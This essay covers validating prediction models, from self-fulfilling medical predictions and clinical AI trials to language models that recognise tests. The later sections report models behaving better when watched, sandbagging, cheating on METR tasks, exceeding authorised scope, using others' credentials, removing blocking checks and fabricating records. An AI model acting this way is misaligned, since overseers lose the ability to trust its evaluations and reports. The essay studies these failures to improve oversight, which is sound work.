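Acting on a prediction can make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and then try to prevent it. Suppose a model correctly gives some patients a 30% risk, and nurses telephone everyone whose risk is above 20%. If the calls work and only 15% return, the model will look miscalibrated. If engineers then retrain it on the new records, it will give these patients a 15% risk, the nurses will stop calling, and readmissions will go back up to 30%.

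Other predictions are self-fulfilling. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below the threshold, so they don't get ECMO and more of them die. If the technology improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it doesn't use ECMO on them.

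Some of these patients would have died even with the machine. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such predictions as self-fulfilling too, because they affect how a death comes about even if they do not cause it. The hospital records a correct prediction in either case, so it cannot tell from its records which patients it could have saved.

The network that predicts surgery from chest scans is especially prone to this problem, because surgeons decide who has surgery. If they operate on a patient partly because the network gave her a probability of 0.9, the prediction will count as correct whether or not she needed the operation.

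### A harmful model whose score improves

A hospital that sent its asthma patients home would soon see far more of them die than the network had predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that in other cases a model can do harm while its usual score stays the same or improves.

The paper considers a treatment that doctors have so far given to everyone or to no one. A new model predicts the outcome from one yes-or-no feature that the doctors used to ignore, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. The model is harmful if one group of patients has worse outcomes than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it.

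In the paper's main example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then continues radiotherapy only for patients with slow-growing tumours, because they live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

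The table adds invented figures and compares this example with a helpful model, which selects people at high risk of a heart attack to receive a drug that nobody received before. Each example divides the patients equally between two groups.

| | Radiotherapy | Heart drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group whose treatment changes | Fast-growing tumours lose radiotherapy | High-risk patients gain the drug |
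| Outcome in that group | Survival falls from 40% to 20% | Heart attacks fall from 40% to 20% |
| Outcome in the other group | 60% survive, as before | 10% have a heart attack, as before |
| Outcome overall | Survival falls from 50% to 40% | Heart attacks fall from 25% to 15% |
| AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

The AUC measures how well the model separates patients with different outcomes. Withdrawing radiotherapy from patients who already had worse prospects widens the gap between them and the other patients, which raises the AUC. The heart drug lowers the AUC by narrowing the gap. A manager who went by the AUC alone would therefore keep the harmful model and drop the helpful one.

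Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival, and the hospital gives it only to patients with good predicted survival, the AUC cannot fall, however well or badly the model did on past records. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

Calibration is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so it is no longer calibrated. The heart model, which predicted heart attacks for 40% of the high-risk group, is no longer calibrated either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated after deployment only if each group's treatment stays the same or the change in treatment doesn't affect that group's outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated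 both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed the outcome.

The proof depends on the model having a single yes-or-no feature. With more features, gains and losses could cancel out among patients with the same prediction. If half the patients given a 30% risk moved to 20% and the other half to 40%, the model would still look calibrated even though using it had changed every patient's risk. The conclusion also does not apply when a hospital uses predictions only for planning, such as reserving operating slots.

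Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for focusing on predictive performance when they recommend monitoring medical AI, and the criticism is justified for models that guide treatment. If a model was well calibrated on past records, a hospital could do better by comparing new outcomes with the model's predictions, which estimate what would have happened under the old policy. But other changes at the hospital could account for any difference.

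### Knowledge of patients and knowledge of the network

The radiotherapy model uses one feature and one threshold, so anyone can understand it completely, but using it would still shorten lives. The cancer centre needs to know what radiotherapy does for patients with fast-growing tumours, not more about how the model works. Intervening on a network's internals would not supply this causal knowledge of the world.

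A hospital may therefore need causal knowledge about its patients without needing an explanation of how the network works. It can get that knowledge from a randomised trial in which chance decides which doctors see the predictions. Apart from chance differences, the two groups of patients then differ only in the effects of their doctors seeing the predictions. Van Geloven and colleagues note that purely predictive methods are enough to estimate treatment effects when the data come from randomised trials. The hospital can estimate E[Y | do(X = x)] by counting outcomes in each group, which is all that Reichenbach's straight rule requires.

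A more direct test is to randomise the predictions themselves. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random and checking whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If a share a of one group and b of the other have the outcome, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

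N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

Telling 20% from 10% takes about 98 cases per group, and telling 11% from 10% takes about 7,200. A study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many cases. The test assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it could miss an effect that helps some people and harms as many others. Lenders could perhaps run such a test, but few hospitals would give doctors random predictions about seriously ill patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend instead giving the model's real predictions to some caregivers, chosen at random, and no predictions to the others.

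### Trials of models in use

The largest recent trial, MASAI, tested AI support for breast cancer screening in Sweden. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity* reports that developers had trained, validated and tested the software on more than 200,000 scans. The software scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

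*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
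| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, which is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial is therefore good evidence that Swedish clinics could avoid much of this work without missing many more cancers, and that evidence does not depend on knowing how the software scores a mammogram.

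It is less clear how much the women gained. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow the women for much longer and count deaths.

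*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes another trial that did count deaths. It tested a system that predicted death from electrocardiograms and warned doctors about high-risk patients. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received the system's reports, compared with 4.3% when they did not. In the high-risk group, the warnings cut the death rate by about 31%. A model calibrated on patients whose doctors received no warnings would therefore overestimate deaths among patients whose doctors did, as expected if the warnings save lives.

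Some predictions don't lead doctors to do anything useful. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of software that detects weak pumping of the heart. About 17% of patients had a heart ultrasound whether or not their doctors received the software's results, and death rates were similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%. The software may have been accurate, but there is no sign that it changed how many patients were scanned or died.

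Before-and-after comparisons are cheaper than trials but harder to interpret. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), an American hospital group, announced that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced an AI warning system at 11 hospitals. The odds of death fell by 24%, but by only 18% after the researchers adjusted for the patients' risk. The patients in the later period were therefore probably less ill to begin with, and they may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure.

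Even a good randomised trial measures the combined effect of the software, the doctors and the rules for using it. MASAI does not establish what would happen in a country where only one radiologist normally reads each scan, or if Swedish radiologists came to rely more heavily on the software. The trial could also have missed harm to a small group of women, because it reported an average result and each half had fewer than a hundred interval cancers.

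Trials are also slow. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. By then, a clinic might be buying a newer version of the software. The clinic could run both versions on the same mammograms. If they gave the same scores and highlighted the same areas, the trial's results would apply to the new version too. If they often differed, the clinic would need to find out what happened to the women whose scans were scored differently, and might need another trial.

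## Whether the system can tell a test from real use

A clinic that compares two versions of its software on old mammograms assumes that the software treats old images as it would new ones. This assumption is safe if the program gives the same image the same score whoever submits it. It is less safe if the input contains signs of a test and the system responds to them. Predictive validation treats behaviour in tests as a sample of behaviour in use, but a system that can tell the two apart may pass every test and still behave badly in use.

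### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory emissions test. The cars kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit during the test but emitted far more on ordinary roads.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken with portable instruments on American roads. Emissions from the two Volkswagens reached about 20 and 35 times the limit, while those from a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW was a useful comparison because hills and traffic raise emissions from any diesel car, so higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not by themselves prove that a car detects the test. California's regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to detect the test.

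The researchers found the problem by measuring emissions on the road, without reading the cars' code. Computer scientists later found the routine in the software, but by then they knew what to look for. The cars would have kept passing further runs of the official test. The road measurements worked because the researchers could record real use and because the Volkswagens exceeded the limit on almost every drive. If the fault had appeared on one drive in a million, three cars would have been far too few to reveal it.

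### What a clean record can distinguish

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new system is sound, meaning it never misbehaves. She thinks there is a 9% chance that it is faulty, meaning it misbehaves in 1% of cases whether or not it is being tested, and a 1% chance that it is test-sensitive, meaning it misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never in a test.

By Bayes' rule, she should multiply each probability by the chance of the observed record under that hypothesis, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The chance of n clean tests is 1 for a sound or test-sensitive system and 0.99^n for a faulty one.

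| Clean tests | Sound | Faulty | Test-sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 3.5% | 1.06% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 0.06% | 1.10% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | Below 0.001% | 1.10% |

The tests nearly rule out the faulty system. But the sound system is still 90 times as probable as the test-sensitive one, and another million tests without a failure would not change that ratio.

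The separation theorem also concerned systems with identical test scores, but in that case a tester could expose network B by inventing a scan with a pacemaker. Invented inputs don't help here if the system detects that they are invented.

The test record doesn't change the odds that a system is test-sensitive, so those odds depend on how probable such systems were before testing. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. The trials cannot distinguish candidates who want to help from those who behave well only until they have the job. Training also selects models by their behaviour, so it could in principle produce either kind.

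The analogy gives a reason to take the possibility seriously but no estimate of how probable it is. Cotra reports that optimists doubt trained models will have long-term goals and find the comparison with job applicants too anthropomorphic. Pessimists, in her account, expect schemers to be the kind of model that training produces most easily. But a system can behave differently in tests without having any goals, as Volkswagen's cars did.

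### Signs that language models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the simplest way to detect this awareness is to search the written reasoning for remarks about tests. However, that reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer.

In September 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. These remarks affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of the remarks in o3's training. During one stretch of capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests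 that prompted such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, it stayed at zero.

They also tracked metagaming, their term for a broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, and more recent training runs have shown a similar rise. It was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

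On a test of whether the model would falsify logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that capabilities training and o3's release, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write its metagaming down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which.

A different approach is to ask the models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them where each came from. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American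 models within a few months.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The measure is also sensitive to irrelevant details. All the models rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other companies' models.

Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the activations of six open models separated test questions from real users' messages, with an area under the curve above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one. The result makes the absence of any mention of a test poor evidence that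 a model has not noticed it, although some of the signal may reflect ordinary differences in style between exam questions and chat messages.

### Imperfect recognition

A clean test record keeps some of its value if the system sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Suppose a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at a fixed rate otherwise. Suppose also that it distinguishes tests from real use as well as the best model in Li and colleagues' study, which scored 0.89, and that its levels of suspicion in tests and in real use follow bell curves of equal width. The more readily this system suspects a test, the fewer tests it misses, but the more often it also behaves well in real use.

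The table applies the 3/n bound to the tests that such a system fails to recognise. Its last column shows how often the system could misbehave in real use and still have a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

| Unrecognised tests out of 10,000 | Share of real cases where it suspects no test | Upper bound on misbehaviour in real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 (it cannot recognise tests) | 100% | 0.03% |
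| 1,000 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 28% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

In the worst of these cases, the bound is 150 times as high as the one from the simple calculation. Testing still gives a bound there, but it would give none if the system could always tell a test from real use. If newer models keep getting better at telling the two apart, developers will learn less from each clean test.

### How behaviour changes

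Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a system does, and the change does not always make the system look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' decisions in real use with similar decisions in a safety test of whether a programming agent respects warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs contained a statement by the model that it was in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs.

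How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Hsu and Arnesen confirmed this with an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but stating its aim correctly raised the success rate substantially, and stating it incorrectly lowered it substantially. Although the test cases matched the real cases only approximately, the tests were a poor guide to real behaviour, and in this case they made the models look less safe than they were.

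More worryingly, one of Anthropic's models broke a rule less often when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.

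The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study of ten models in which prompts suggesting that someone might monitor the answers changed the share that followed a rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points. By contrast, Anthropic found hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but only modest effects on its behaviour.

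These findings make GPT-6 Astra's clean record in one OpenAI test harder to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack or change. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra wrote about being in a test much more often than Sol did. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded from its own tests of Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

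Apollo's conclusion is right about misbehaviour that depends on whether the system detects a test, but it is too strong as a general statement, because a faulty system that ignored the signs of a test would probably have failed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes the more moderate position, in a note added six days after release, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

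### Scoring a model that cheats

A system can also exploit a test openly, and the testers must then decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test software or used strategies that the task did not allow. The estimate of its time horizon depends mainly on how METR treats those attempts.

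| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done properly but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not determine which estimate to use.

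METR found it reassuring that the model's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This is consistent if training can turn one kind of fault into another, though it may seem to treat every result as bad news. In the first table of this section, a clean record reduces the total probability of trouble from 10% to 1.1%. Suppose instead that a developer finds a faulty system and trains it until it passes. If one in three such repairs makes the system test-sensitive instead of sound, the probability of a test-sensitive system rises from 1% to 4%. The total risk is still below the original 10%, but tests can no longer detect any of it. METR concludes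 that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Whether access to internals helps

If engineers can find the part of a network that represents being in a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model still behaves well. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage Ivanov quotes, the company reports that suppressing one such representation moderately increased misbehaviour, while other representations and random controls had much smaller effects. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

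Another interpretation from Anthropic, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, suppressing this suspicion would remove a safeguard that protects the model in real use.

Internal measurements can also reveal suspicions that a model does not write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of suspicion without any written remark in 6.5% of the model's turns, written remarks without clear internal signs in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Someone who read only the text would have missed most of the suspicion, but the internal method also missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test.

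Blind audits are a more direct way to find out whether access to a model's internals helps auditors, because the organisers know the right answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would rate highly. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, did not.

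This doesn't show that examining the network made the difference, because every team had either both the settings and the data or neither. The data included documents about the graders' errors that the model had learned to exploit, so a team could find strong clues by searching text, without studying any activations. A developer whose model had acquired an objective by accident might have no such documents to find.

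In a later audit, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging (concealing ability in a test). A red team prepared five versions of one language model (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests and left the abilities of the other three intact, but could add harmless quirks to any of the five. A blue team had to identify which versions were sandbagging.

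The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

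Output-based methods did worst, because the red team's quirks made benign models look suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms. Training each model on a single correct answer from the test worked best. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The training changes a network's settings without requiring anyone to understand them, so its success is not evidence for explanation over testing.

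The red team had directly trained the models to underperform. This may make the underperformance harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by itself, but easier to remove. Taylor and colleagues also point out that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

Validation also has theoretical limits. Someone who trains a model can plant behaviours that no practical test of its outputs will reveal. For some types of model, inspecting the model itself will not reveal them either.

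Internals are therefore useful extra evidence on this question, but not yet dependable. They may become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

### What behavioural tests catch

Tests of behaviour still find serious problems, even in models that recognise many tests. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Infobae reports that OpenAI has also given automated auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures, and that these auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating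 records.

These cases show that tests can be useful even when a system can recognise them. A failed test is informative whether or not the system recognised the test, because a sound system would have passed, and so would an unsound one that recognised every test and behaved well in it. But the failures that tests caught do not show how many they missed.

Evidence that links test scores to real use is more valuable. OpenAI built tests from incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence about misbehaviour that OpenAI can detect in use, but much weaker evidence about a system that misbehaves only when nobody will notice. UK AISI acknowledges that its own tests might similarly miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

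### Measuring real use

For common failures, developers could settle the matter by measuring real use, as the West Virginia researchers did. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish the rate of misbehaviour that its tests predict. Independent reviewers would then measure the rate in a random sample of real conversations and compare the two. Hsu and Arnesen say they are starting to track the gap between predicted and actual rates directly. If the gap stayed small from one model to the next, evaluation awareness would be a minor problem for common failures.

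Studying rare and deliberate failures would require larger blind audits. To separate the effects of different kinds of access, the organisers would randomly assign teams to receive the network's settings, the training data, both or neither. They would need dozens of models, many of them benign, so that a team could not succeed by flagging every model. Some models should have become test-sensitive through ordinary training instead of being deliberately made so, although the organisers would then find it harder to know the right answers.

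A more limited check has already begun. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but that the terms give them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception. Researchers from Goodfire will analyse models' internals. Apollo will spend four months examining several claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

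A clean record from internal use is stronger evidence when monitoring is more likely to catch an attempt. Suppose that, before we consider the record, the system is 90 times as likely to be sound as test-sensitive, and that a test-sensitive system would have made one attempt during the period under review. If monitoring had a 90% chance of catching that attempt, a clean record would raise the ratio from 90 to 900. If the chance were only 10%, the ratio would rise to 100.
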